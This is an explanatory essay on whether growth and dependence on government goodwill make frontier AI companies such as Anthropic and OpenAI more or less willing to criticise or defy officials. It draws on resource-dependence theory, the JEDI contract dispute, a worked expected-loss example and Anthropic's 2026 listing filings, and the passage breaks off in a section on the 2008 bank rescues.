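# How size and government relationships affect AI companies' willingness to criticise or defy authorities

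## What it means for an AI company to criticise or cross a government

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They need things that governments control, such as permits, export licences and public contracts, and governments increasingly want their models. Both needs grow as the companies grow, and it is not obvious whether this makes the companies more or less willing to criticise or defy governments. They may keep quiet and do as officials ask because they have more to lose, or they may feel free to refuse because officials cannot easily replace them.

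Whether AI companies will criticise or defy a government matters because there are so few of them. They can decide what customers may do with their models, so a refusal can keep a government from using AI in some way, at least until it finds another supplier. What the companies say in public also matters, since outsiders know little about the newest models. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford's annual survey of the field, reported that developers' average score on an openness index fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and that the most capable models often came with the least disclosure. If the people who know about these models become afraid to speak, legislators lose one of their main sources of information.

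A company's willingness to defy a government does not make the defiance right. Companies can cross a government by fighting a sound safety law as well as by refusing to help with illegal surveillance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power and lobby against restraint.

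In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in the filing for its stock market listing, that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible results, but expected to keep speaking out. Companies list many risks in such filings because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, so the passage is weak evidence that officials will do these things, but better evidence of what a very large AI company thinks it has to lose.

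### The companies and the authorities

Frontier AI companies get their computing power and much of their money from other firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also builds its own frontier models, rent out data centres, and Nvidia designs the chips inside them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Large investors do not always get votes. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity that the co-founders control will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the holders of the non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. But a backer without votes can still pass on pressure, and officials can put pressure on an AI company through its suppliers. Anthropic warned, as Stanciuc noted, that its deals with Amazon,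 Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny.

A government is made up of many people and institutions. In the United States, these include the president and his staff, departments such as Commerce and War (the Pentagon), regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, both houses of Congress and the fifty states. Many of these people, in both parties, would like AI executives to talk less, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), but their complaints differ. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". The Democratic senator Chris Murphy objected to technology billionaires' closeness to President Trump and wanted his party to make the industry's political money a campaign issue.

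A company can therefore please one authority by crossing another. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that in June 2026, while Anthropic was at odds with Washington, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the company a partner in bringing AI into state government. Companies that seem obedient to the White House may likewise be betting on current officials over their successors. The lobbying firm Holland & Knight has warned, according to Tech Policy Press, that Democrats may look into companies' dealings with the Trump administration, including their donations towards the president's White House ballroom.

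### Five meanings of size

Arguments about growth turn on different kinds of growth, and these can pull a company in opposite directions.

Revenue is the simplest measure of an AI company's size. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue from many customers ought to make a company less afraid of losing any one of them, including a government.

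Valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, may have the opposite effect. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming to list at $1.4 trillion. At the rate of its latest quarter, OpenAI would bring in $40 billion a year, so its investors were paying roughly thirty times annual revenue. Most of that price depends on future profits, which a hostile rule could take away.

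Physical investment also ties AI companies to a place. A data centre's owner needs permission to build it and connect it to the grid, and can't move it the way a software company can move its headquarters if it dislikes its treatment. Lynch put the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state needs at peak demand.

The number of users matters because many users are voters, and officials who cripple a product they use every day may lose their votes. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. But people who use a product won't necessarily defend its maker. Curi cited a poll in which most Americans saw AI as bad for society.

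The last meaning, importance to the state, is the hardest to measure. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) argues that Google's interests now resemble reasons of state for the United States. It bases this partly on Google's lobbying and its habit of presenting its technology to the government as essential, but these are better evidence that Google wants to seem indispensable than that it is. The Pentagon's conduct suggests that a company's importance can shrink quickly. About three months after breaking with Anthropic, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reported, though it had every reason to make the switch look easy. The OECD found that technical leadership is highly contested, with a place at the front lasting only a few months, and that nearly all leading models come from the United States or China. This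 evidence suggests that Washington can change suppliers more easily than a government elsewhere can find one at home.

### From private objection to disobedience

Criticising and crossing cover a range of conduct. From mild to severe, it runs roughly like this:

1. Private objection. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, as Fortune reported.
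2. Public criticism of a policy. Anthropic has opposed preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, unless strict federal rules come with it.
3. Public criticism of an official. Musk fell out with Trump in public over spending bills while relying on him for government contracts, and the two later made up, according to the left-leaning outlet AlterNet in *Big Tech is unexpectedly in an awkward spot with Trump*.
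4. Lobbying against a measure. Anthropic came out against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, recounted.
5. Refusing a demand. Apple refused in the 2010s when the FBI asked it for a way into users' phones.
6. Suing. Anthropic has gone to court over the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk, which shuts a company's products out of covered government systems and contracts, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described.
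7. Leaving a market. OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the US government does not support it enough, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. That is the threat of leaving, which costs much less than the act.
8. Disobeying a legal order. In June 2026 this would have meant selling models abroad in breach of the export control. Anthropic switched them off.

The order reflects how directly a company opposes an authority, but more direct opposition does not necessarily bring harsher punishment. A president may resent a personal insult more than a lawsuit his lawyers handle. Private objection and public criticism are speech. Crossing an authority means acting against what officials want, by openly fighting a policy, refusing a demand or suing. A company can do all of these legally.

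### Goodwill, dependence and leverage

Government goodwill is favourable treatment that officials can give or withhold and that the law does not entitle a company to. A permit that the law requires an office to grant is not goodwill, but a quick answer to the application may be. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) describes the stakes as ranging from lucrative contracts to influence over the policies that could define AI companies' future.

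A company's dependence on a government is how much it needs what the government controls, and how hard that is to get elsewhere. A company can depend heavily on a government while earning almost nothing from it, so the most obvious measure, the share of revenue that comes from government, can understate dependence. That share varies widely between companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business, while Anthropic put government contracts at under 1% of its annual revenue. Anthropic still worried that official attitudes could damage its relationships with commercial customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that when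 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions.

Leverage is a company's ability to make things harder for a government by refusing, leaving or withholding its product. A company can have leverage over a government and still depend on it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Washington and the technology giants as "codependent" because the government wants AI to stay ahead of China and the companies want help with energy, chips and minerals. In a dispute, the side that would take longer to find a substitute will probably give way.

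Compliance means doing what an authority demands, for whatever reason. A company can comply and still object, as Anthropic did when it switched off its models and argued against the order in the same weeks. Anticipatory compliance means changing conduct to suit officials before they ask. An opinion writer in the Miami Herald thought Trump's "Preventing Woke AI" executive order of July 2025 invited this. The writer argued that the order did not change what companies may do with their products, but made basic ethical protections politically risky to keep by labelling them "woke". That incentive is plausible, but it is harder to prove that a company acted on it, because there is no demand to cite and a company that drops a safeguard out of caution can always call it a product decision.

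### Telling agreement from fear

A company's willingness to cross a government is what it would do if it disagreed with the government and had the means to act. Its behaviour doesn't reveal this willingness when it agrees with the government or lacks the means to oppose it, such as money for a lawsuit or another source of chips. Suppose a company that builds data centres praises a president for speeding up permits for power plants, and would have praised any president for that. The praise shows neither that the company is submissive nor that it speaks its mind.

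In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, criticised Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a blog post about how far the company and the administration agreed. According to Axios, his examples included Anthropic's federal contracts and its public backing for the president's AI plans. Amodei may have meant all of it. The criticism explains the timing of the post, and perhaps its emphasis on agreement, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed its views.

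Open defiance is far better evidence of a company's attitude to a government demand than silence is. A company that refuses a demand almost certainly disagreed with it and was able and willing to refuse, whereas a silent company may have agreed, been unable to object or been unwilling to. Even a refusal need not show much courage. Alpert (2026), a former Biden administration official, argues in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it* that Apple refused the FBI because it calculated that consumer sentiment mattered more than the displeasure of one part of the government.

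Officials may also agree with a company because they have adopted its view. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass described an "uncharitable read" that technology executives had cosied up to the White House and were directing its decisions. If that is right, the companies have little to fear, and the problem is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry instead of the public.

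One way to separate these explanations is to look at what a company does when the government changes but its interests do not. *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, in The New York Times, reports that AI executives asked Washington to regulate them for about two years under President Biden, then lobbied for fewer rules under Trump. The shift suggests that they tailored at least one of the two positions to the audience, but it does not show which. The newspaper called the earlier approach "meeker", which would make the request for regulation the deferential one. Trump, who is not a neutral witness, gave a different account. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* quotes him telling an audience at the University of Alabama in May 2025, in cruder terms, that technology leaders had all hated him in his first term and were now flattering him.

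The test is also unreliable when something else changes at the same time. The AI Now Institute found that Washington's turn towards promoting the industry had begun late in Biden's term, so the change of president does not mark a clean break. Companies also sometimes change position because of what a bill says. Anthropic opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, a later California bill that Lansing calls far weaker. Newsom was governor throughout, and the difference between the bills explains the change well enough without any fear of him.

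Private statements that differ from public ones are stronger evidence. According to AlterNet, Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that he believed Trump had targeted him partly because Anthropic had not donated to Trump's campaign. Anthropic's filing for investors refers only to "influential political figures" and does not name the president. Lawyers surely account for some of that difference, since they would tone down any such document. Still, the memo shows that Anthropic's leadership had a complaint.

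When a group's interest in a matter is known, its silence can suggest that it is withholding criticism, though this is weaker evidence than a leak. Technology leaders who compete for foreign engineers cheered when Trump, as a candidate, floated automatic green cards for foreign graduates of American colleges. Axios observed in May 2025 that they were relatively quiet when he halted student visa interviews and tried to keep foreign students out of Harvard. They very likely still wanted the engineers, but some may have objected privately or saved their influence for something they wanted more.

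Comparing similar companies also helps show how much of a company's conduct its circumstances explain. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended his company's government work. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* quotes him as saying that it would be "bad for society" if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked who was in charge, and that the government "is supposed to be more powerful than private companies". The two frontier AI companies responded differently to the same administration, so neither the administration's power nor the companies' place at the frontier can fully explain their conduct. Altman may well believe what he said, but OpenAI was doing business with the government at the time, and his principle would be easier to judge if it had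 gone against the company's interests.

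## The argument that growth makes a company depend on government goodwill

The argument that AI companies become more timid as they grow has five premises:

1. Growth multiplies a company's needs for things that governments control.
2. Officials have discretion over whether, when and on what terms the company gets them.
3. The company cannot easily get them elsewhere.
4. Officials use their discretion against companies that displease them.
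5. Managers foresee this and hold back.

If all five premises are true, a larger company will, other things being equal, criticise officials less and refuse them less often. The first three together mean that growth brings dependence. Even if those three are true, the conclusion could be false, because officials might leave their critics alone or managers might see the danger and speak anyway.

### Need, alternatives and sunk investment

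The idea that dependence combines need with a lack of alternatives goes back to the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Roughly, dependence is need divided by alternatives, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Nobody can measure need and alternatives well enough to calculate the ratio, but it shows why growth doesn't necessarily make a company more dependent. If a company needs three times as much electricity and three times as many places compete to supply it, the company is no more dependent than before.

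Emerson also described how the weaker party can reduce the imbalance of power. It can learn to want less, find other suppliers, join forces with others in its position, or give the stronger party something that makes the relationship worth keeping, such as status. For example, an executive can give a president status through flattery.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this thinking to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation's dependence rests on how important a resource is to it, how much discretion an outsider has over the resource, and how few others can supply it. These factors closely match the first three premises. Pfeffer and Salancik also split importance into the size of the exchange and its criticality, meaning whether the organisation could keep working without the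 resource. Electricity is a small part of what an office spends, but few offices could function without it. Similarly, Anthropic can depend on a government that buys very little from it.

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, that a company can lose bargaining power with a government after it invests. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among countries, and governments offer it good terms. Once it has dug a mine, it can't move the mine elsewhere, so the government raises taxes or rewrites the contract. Scholars call this the obsolescing bargain. A data centre is as fixed in place as a mine, but its chips fall behind within a few years, and a government that mistreats the owner may not get the next generation. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on American manufacturers' subsidiaries in developing countries.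 He did not find the steady shift of power towards host governments that others had found in mining, and he attributed this to changing technology. By that reasoning, an AI company that has stopped building should have the most to fear from a government.

### The levers

Officials can help or hurt a particular AI company in at least seven ways, and the company's exposure to some of these increases faster than to others as it grows.

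As an AI company grows, its need for power and data-centre permits grows faster than its other needs from government. A developer that rents a few hundred chips by the hour needs no permit, because the owner of the data centre already has one. A company that takes over whole sites may have to wait for new permits, even if its landlord handles them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, the data-centre firm TeraWulf has disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, to be delivered across 2027 and 2028. TeraWulf is responsible for the permits, but if they are late, its tenant can't run its models there.

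Chip supply and export licences matter more once a company wants data centres and customers abroad. The US Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may go to which countries, and it can restrict AI models too, as the June 2026 export controls showed. Officials have unusual freedom in these decisions because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of them from the usual rules for court review of agency actions.

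Government purchases grow much more slowly than the rest of the business. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The full $200 million would equal about 1.2% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. The larger danger is that private customers follow the government's example. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protections in their contracts.

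Antitrust, merger and securities reviews rarely affect a small company, which has no market power and makes few deals large enough for regulators to examine. A very large company faces all three. The Federal Trade Commission had an inquiry open when Anthropic filed to list its shares, according to Stanciuc, and the company needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let the listing go ahead. Under American law, a registration for new shares takes effect automatically after twenty days unless the company asks for a delay. Companies nearly always ask, because they want the regulator's agreement first, and Anthropic did so on the cover of its filing. The SEC therefore has influence over the listing date, which matters to a company raising tens of billions.

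The government can put pressure on a company through its employees' immigration status. Rahman found that Anthropic had 219 approvals for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. If the government charged its proposed fee of $103,265 for each approval, the total cost would be $22.6 million, or about three hours of Anthropic's revenue. Losing the employees would hurt the company far more, since a handful of researchers can be very hard to replace. The administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that many foreign workers need in order to get green cards. The suspensions do not show a political motive, but they do show that officials can apply immigration restrictions to individual companies.

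Copyright gives officials less leverage over AI companies. The plaintiffs are mostly authors and publishers, and judges decide the cases. Anthropic's largest copyright cost so far, the $1.5 billion settlement it agreed with authors in 2025, did not depend on any official's goodwill. However, a larger company is more attractive to sue, and Congress could save the whole industry enormous sums by declaring that training on copyrighted work is legal. So officials can use copyright mainly to offer AI companies a favour.

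Finally, a government can put pressure on a company's partners. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this in March 2026, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he wrote that the government had far more leverage over private companies than people had realised. It has contracts with the big technology companies that Anthropic relies on for chips and funding, and could make dropping Anthropic an "unspoken condition" of those contracts. Patel also mentioned antitrust enforcement and permits for new power plants, though he overstated the federal government's role in the permits. States and local governments approve most American power plants, while federal agencies license nuclear reactors and oversee transmission between states.

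Pressure through a business partner is the hardest kind to detect, because the official never has to deal with the target. Anthropic, for example, could be vulnerable through its contract with SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice. An official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could pressure SpaceX, which relies on good relations with federal agencies, and SpaceX could end the contract without giving a political reason. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

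Patel himself saw a limit to pressure through partners. As AI becomes part of everything technology companies make, a company forced to choose between its AI supplier and a Pentagon contract worth a tiny share of its revenue may well drop the Pentagon. The partners already have a financial stake in Anthropic, and Google's cloud business alone expects about $121.3 billion from it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also need permits and face antitrust enforcers, so officials can threaten them with more than a lost contract. The three companies also sell competing AI models. Anthropic told investors that companies which are at once its backers, suppliers, customers and competitors have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion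 AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

### Discretion and ways out

Growth protects a company from some government decisions but not others. With more lawyers, cash and customers, a large company can easily absorb the loss of a government contract or pay a visa fee that would ruin a start-up. But its whole output depends on getting power, chips and permission to sell abroad, and no amount of commercial revenue makes up for being refused them.

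Rules also limit what officials can do with permits and licences. An agency that turns down a proper application usually has to give reasons, and a court can overturn a decision that makes no sense. This protects a company fairly well against outright refusal, but much less against delay. An agency can ask another round of questions or put off reviewing the file, and few judges will infer malice from a six-month delay. A delay of that length can cost billions if the company has promised to pay for computing power from a fixed date.

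American states compete for data centres with tax breaks, so a company that falls out with one governor can build in another state. The federal government is harder to avoid because its export rules also apply to American chips abroad. A company that wanted to move its computing to the Gulf states, for example, has needed the Commerce Department's permission to send the most advanced chips there, so even moving abroad has depended on federal goodwill.

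Finding other suppliers can shift a company's dependence without reducing it. KSL reported that Anthropic was moving from relying entirely on rented cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. This makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it also brings the company into more direct contact with the grid operators and permitting offices that the cloud companies used to deal with on its behalf.

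### A worked example

A manager deciding whether to cross an official can, in theory, add up the cost lever by lever. For each lever, the manager estimates how much likelier officials are to use it if the company crosses them (Δp) and what the company would lose if they did (L). The company should cross the official only if the benefit, B, is larger than the total:

B > Δp₁L₁ + Δp₂L₂ + … + ΔpₙLₙ

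In an invented example, a small AI developer has revenue of $50 million a year and rents its computing power, while a very large one has revenue of $50 billion a year and holds long-term commitments.

| Lever | Small developer | Giant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and data-centre permits | none | 5% × $10bn = $500m |
| Chip supply and export licences | 1% × $10m = $0.1m | 5% × $8bn = $400m |
| Procurement | 10% × $5m = $0.5m | 20% × $500m = $100m |
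| Antitrust, merger and securities review | none | 5% × $5bn = $250m |
| Visas | 2% × $10m = $0.2m | 5% × $1bn = $50m |
| Copyright | none | 1% × $5bn = $50m |
| Pressure on partners | 2% × $40m = $0.8m | 2% × $20bn = $400m |
| Total expected loss | $1.6m | $1.75bn |
| Share of annual revenue | 3.2% | 3.5% |

The giant's expected loss is about 1,100 times the small developer's, but as a share of revenue the two losses are almost the same. So whether growth makes a company more cautious depends on whether the benefit of opposing the official grows too.

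Suppose that publicly criticising a bad policy is worth $5 million to either company, because the policy would cost each about that much or because the founders care that strongly. The small developer speaks, since $5 million is more than $1.6 million, but the giant keeps quiet. Now suppose instead that an official demands something customers would hate, and that giving in would cost each company 5% of its revenue. Refusing is worth $2.5 million to the small developer and $2.5 billion to the giant, and both refuse. The value of criticism stays roughly fixed as a company grows, while the value of protecting its main business rises with revenue. Growth should therefore discourage criticism more than it discourages refusals that protect the main business, and a company could criticise less as it grows without becoming more obedient.

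The sum doesn't account for connections between the losses. They can overlap, since a company that can't sell its models has less use for a new data centre, and an angry official may act against a company in several ways at once. Averages also don't show the risk of ruin. A 2% chance of losing $40 million looks modest in the table, but the small developer would lose four-fifths of a year's revenue and might not survive. A start-up that sells mostly to one government agency can be far more exposed for its size than a very large company.

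Long-term spending commitments also affect the comparison, because a company must keep paying them when its sales fall. Suppose a small developer with $50 million in annual revenue and a giant with $50 billion each make a 10% profit, and a government order stops a fifth of their sales for a year. The small developer spends $45 million a year, of which $40 million rises and falls with its sales. It loses $10 million in revenue, saves $8 million in costs, and still makes $3 million. The giant spends $45 billion, of which $40 billion is fixed. It loses $10 billion in revenue but saves only $1 billion, so its $5 billion profit becomes a $4 billion loss. This difference comes from the giant's fixed costs, since a giant that rented everything by the month would fare as well as the small developer relative to its size.

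Renting computing power by the month costs more, though. Rijo reported that Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on two items, one of which was $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term agreements at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. Long contracts can save a growing AI company a great deal, but each one makes an interruption by the government more expensive.

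### Whether officials punish companies that displease them

The best-known claim that a technology company lost a contract because of a president's hostility concerns JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure. The Pentagon planned to pay one company up to $10 billion over ten years to run much of its cloud computing, and most observers expected Amazon to win. In July 2019 President Trump said he was hearing "tremendous complaints" about the contract and would look into it. His new defence secretary, Mark Esper, ordered a review, and in October the Pentagon chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, arguing that Trump had put pressure on officials because he disliked Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, who also owned The Washington Post.

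There is decent evidence that Trump wanted Amazon to lose. Guy Snodgrass, a former speechwriter for the previous defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote in his memoir *Holding the Line* (2019) that Trump told Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid, and that Mattis did not do it. The evidence that Trump's wishes changed the result is much weaker. In April 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, on the available evidence, the White House had not pressured the officials who judged the bids. But he could not rule out influence from above, because the White House had claimed privilege over its communications and witnesses did not answer questions about them.

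No court settled the question of bias either. A judge stopped work on the contract in February 2020 because the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in assessing part of Microsoft's bid, rather than because of bias. In April 2021 the court allowed Amazon's bias claim to proceed, but three months later the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying its needs had changed. In 2022 it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

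JEDI shows that a president can plausibly want to use procurement against a critic, and that a company can spend years and a great deal of money without finding out whether he did. That uncertainty may be enough for the argument about dependence, because a reasonable fear that the last company suffered for its politics can make a manager cautious even without proof. The contract was also small relative to Amazon's size. It was worth at most about $1 billion a year, while Amazon's cloud business took in $35 billion in 2019.

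Broader evidence suggests that politics affects who gets government contracts. In a 2013 study of the boards of large American companies, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So found that after Republicans took both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, companies with former Republican officials on their boards gained contracts compared with companies that had former Democratic ones. Favouring connected companies is not quite the same as punishing critics, but either way the company out of favour loses business.

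A fair objection is that open punishment also harms officials. It brings lawsuits and bad publicity, and it makes other suppliers wonder whether they will be next. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, although an appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk the following month. These harms give officials a reason to punish companies rarely, but they do little to reassure a cautious manager. One visible case can frighten a whole industry, and officials can also use delays and private remarks to partners, which leave little for a court to examine.

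### Whether dependent organisations hold back

Few studies have directly examined whether government contractors criticise officials less. The closest evidence is about other organisations that take public money, and it is mixed.

Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli, in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011), studied Argentina's four main newspapers, all private businesses, from 1998 to 2007. In months when a newspaper received more government advertising, it gave government corruption scandals less space on its front page. A typical increase in advertising was associated with about a quarter of a front page less coverage that month. The advertising may have led newspapers to reduce their coverage, or the government may have rewarded newspapers that were already friendly.

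A 2004 article by Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz reached a different result for American non-profit groups. Using a national survey of religious congregations and repeated surveys of charities in Minneapolis and St Paul, they found that government funding did not suppress political activity. In some analyses, the groups with government money were more active. But a charity that lobbies to protect its grant counts as politically active even if it criticises no one. This result is compatible with the earlier one if dependence changes what an organisation says more than how often it speaks.

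In 1979, Salancik found that defence contractors' responsiveness to pressure for affirmative action for women was related to how much they depended on sales to the government. This supports the idea that dependence encourages compliance, though he studied what contractors did about a government policy, not what they said. It also shows that compliance can be good, since the policy was meant to stop discrimination.

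### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's listing documents from October and November 2026 allow a more direct test because they set out the company's commitments, fears and intentions together. The October filing left the total of its commitments blank. An amendment on 2 November put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, as Rijo reported. Another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter that ended on that date was $16.96 billion. A year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due, and the company would also have salaries to pay.

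Revenue was twelve times as high as in the same quarter a year earlier, so that comparison does not mean the company is in trouble. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the first year's rate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments, about a quarter of the total at the time, carried conditions or termination rights. However, the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

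Much of the remaining spending is also locked in. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, which KSL described in September, Anthropic said about its deal with Google that "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", and that similar terms applied to Amazon. It could leave its contract with Microsoft only if Microsoft broke the terms and failed to fix the breach. If a government stopped Anthropic from selling a model, customers could stop paying for it well before Anthropic's own payment obligations ended.

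Rahman reported that Anthropic's managers warned investors of political risks, including investigations, selective enforcement, restrictions on licences, and trouble over contracts and visas. They also said that government actions could seriously harm the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard.

These warnings appear in a risk section of about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some of the dangers were still hypothetical. For example, the filing identified no visa action that officials had completed against the company's staff, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026). But Anthropic could point to real events for other dangers, including the president's order in February that federal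 agencies stop using its models, and it said these events could cost it material amounts of revenue.

The prospectus supports only half of the fifth premise. The managers foresee retaliation, but they told investors that they expected to keep backing political groups and speaking about AI policy. If dependence reliably silenced companies, one with $900 billion of commitments and an open dispute with the White House would probably have told its new shareholders that it planned to do less of both.

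However, stating an intention is easy, and a company that has built its reputation on warning about AI would look foolish if it announced that it was giving up. Holding back can also take forms that no filing would record, such as a milder speech or a decision not to start a fight. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, that restraint was probably aimed at investors rather than officials, but it still suggests that the company's managers will soften what they say when they need something from the listener.

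Anthropic's managers also have less to fear from shareholders than most. The founders hold a voting majority, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, so ordinary investors can't easily remove a chief executive whose opinions cost them money. Managers without that protection might see the same risks and keep quiet. But the protection alone doesn't make managers outspoken. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control most of those at its parent company, Alphabet, yet neither company has fought the administration as openly as Anthropic has.

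## The argument that size gives a company the power to refuse

The opposite argument starts from what a government loses when it falls out with a large AI company. It has four premises:

1. Governments need the investment and tax revenue that AI companies bring, and increasingly need their models.
2. A government cannot replace a large AI company quickly or cheaply.
3. A large company can afford to lose a contract and fight in court.
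4. Scarce staff and valuable customers reward a company for refusing, or punish it for giving in.

If all four premises are true, a company should find it easier to refuse a demand as it grows, and officials who understand this should make fewer demands. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### Why governments need business

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of the first premise in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, managers decide how much to invest, whom to hire and where to build. Voters blame politicians for unemployment, but politicians can't order a company to invest. They have to offer inducements and consider whether a new tax or rule will discourage investment before they pass it. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Companies can have this influence without lobbying or making threats, since an official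 who fears that a tax will cause job losses may drop it before any executive complains.

Lindblom's account explains the power of business as a whole better than the power of any one company. If Anthropic cancelled a data centre, a competitor might take over the site and its grid connection, and the state would still get the jobs. Tax revenue gives an AI company even less power. A company that makes a loss pays little tax on profits, and many states give data centres tax breaks to attract them, though the company's staff do pay income tax.

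Governments' need for models is different, because only a few companies can build the best ones. This gives a company more power when a government can't easily switch to a competitor.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. But if leaving is very easy, people may go without complaining. Loyalty can keep them arguing for longer.

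An AI company can stop selling to a government or leave the country altogether. Growth often makes it easier to stop selling, because government contracts become a smaller share of revenue, but harder to leave if the company has tied itself to data centres in the country. A very large American AI company can therefore credibly threaten to stop supplying the army, but not to leave the United States.

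Leaving a foreign market is easier, especially if the company can leave only part of it. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, because it found the regulators unpredictable. Meta lost little by doing this, since it gave those models away for free and kept its social networks running in Europe.

### The bank rescues of 2008

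Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014) examines what happens when governments press large companies that differ in their ability to do business elsewhere. It compares how the British and American governments rescued their banks in October 2008. Both governments wanted healthy banks to take public money along with weak ones. If only weak banks took it, investors would see which banks were in trouble. Taxpayers would also do better if they owned part of the banks most likely to recover.

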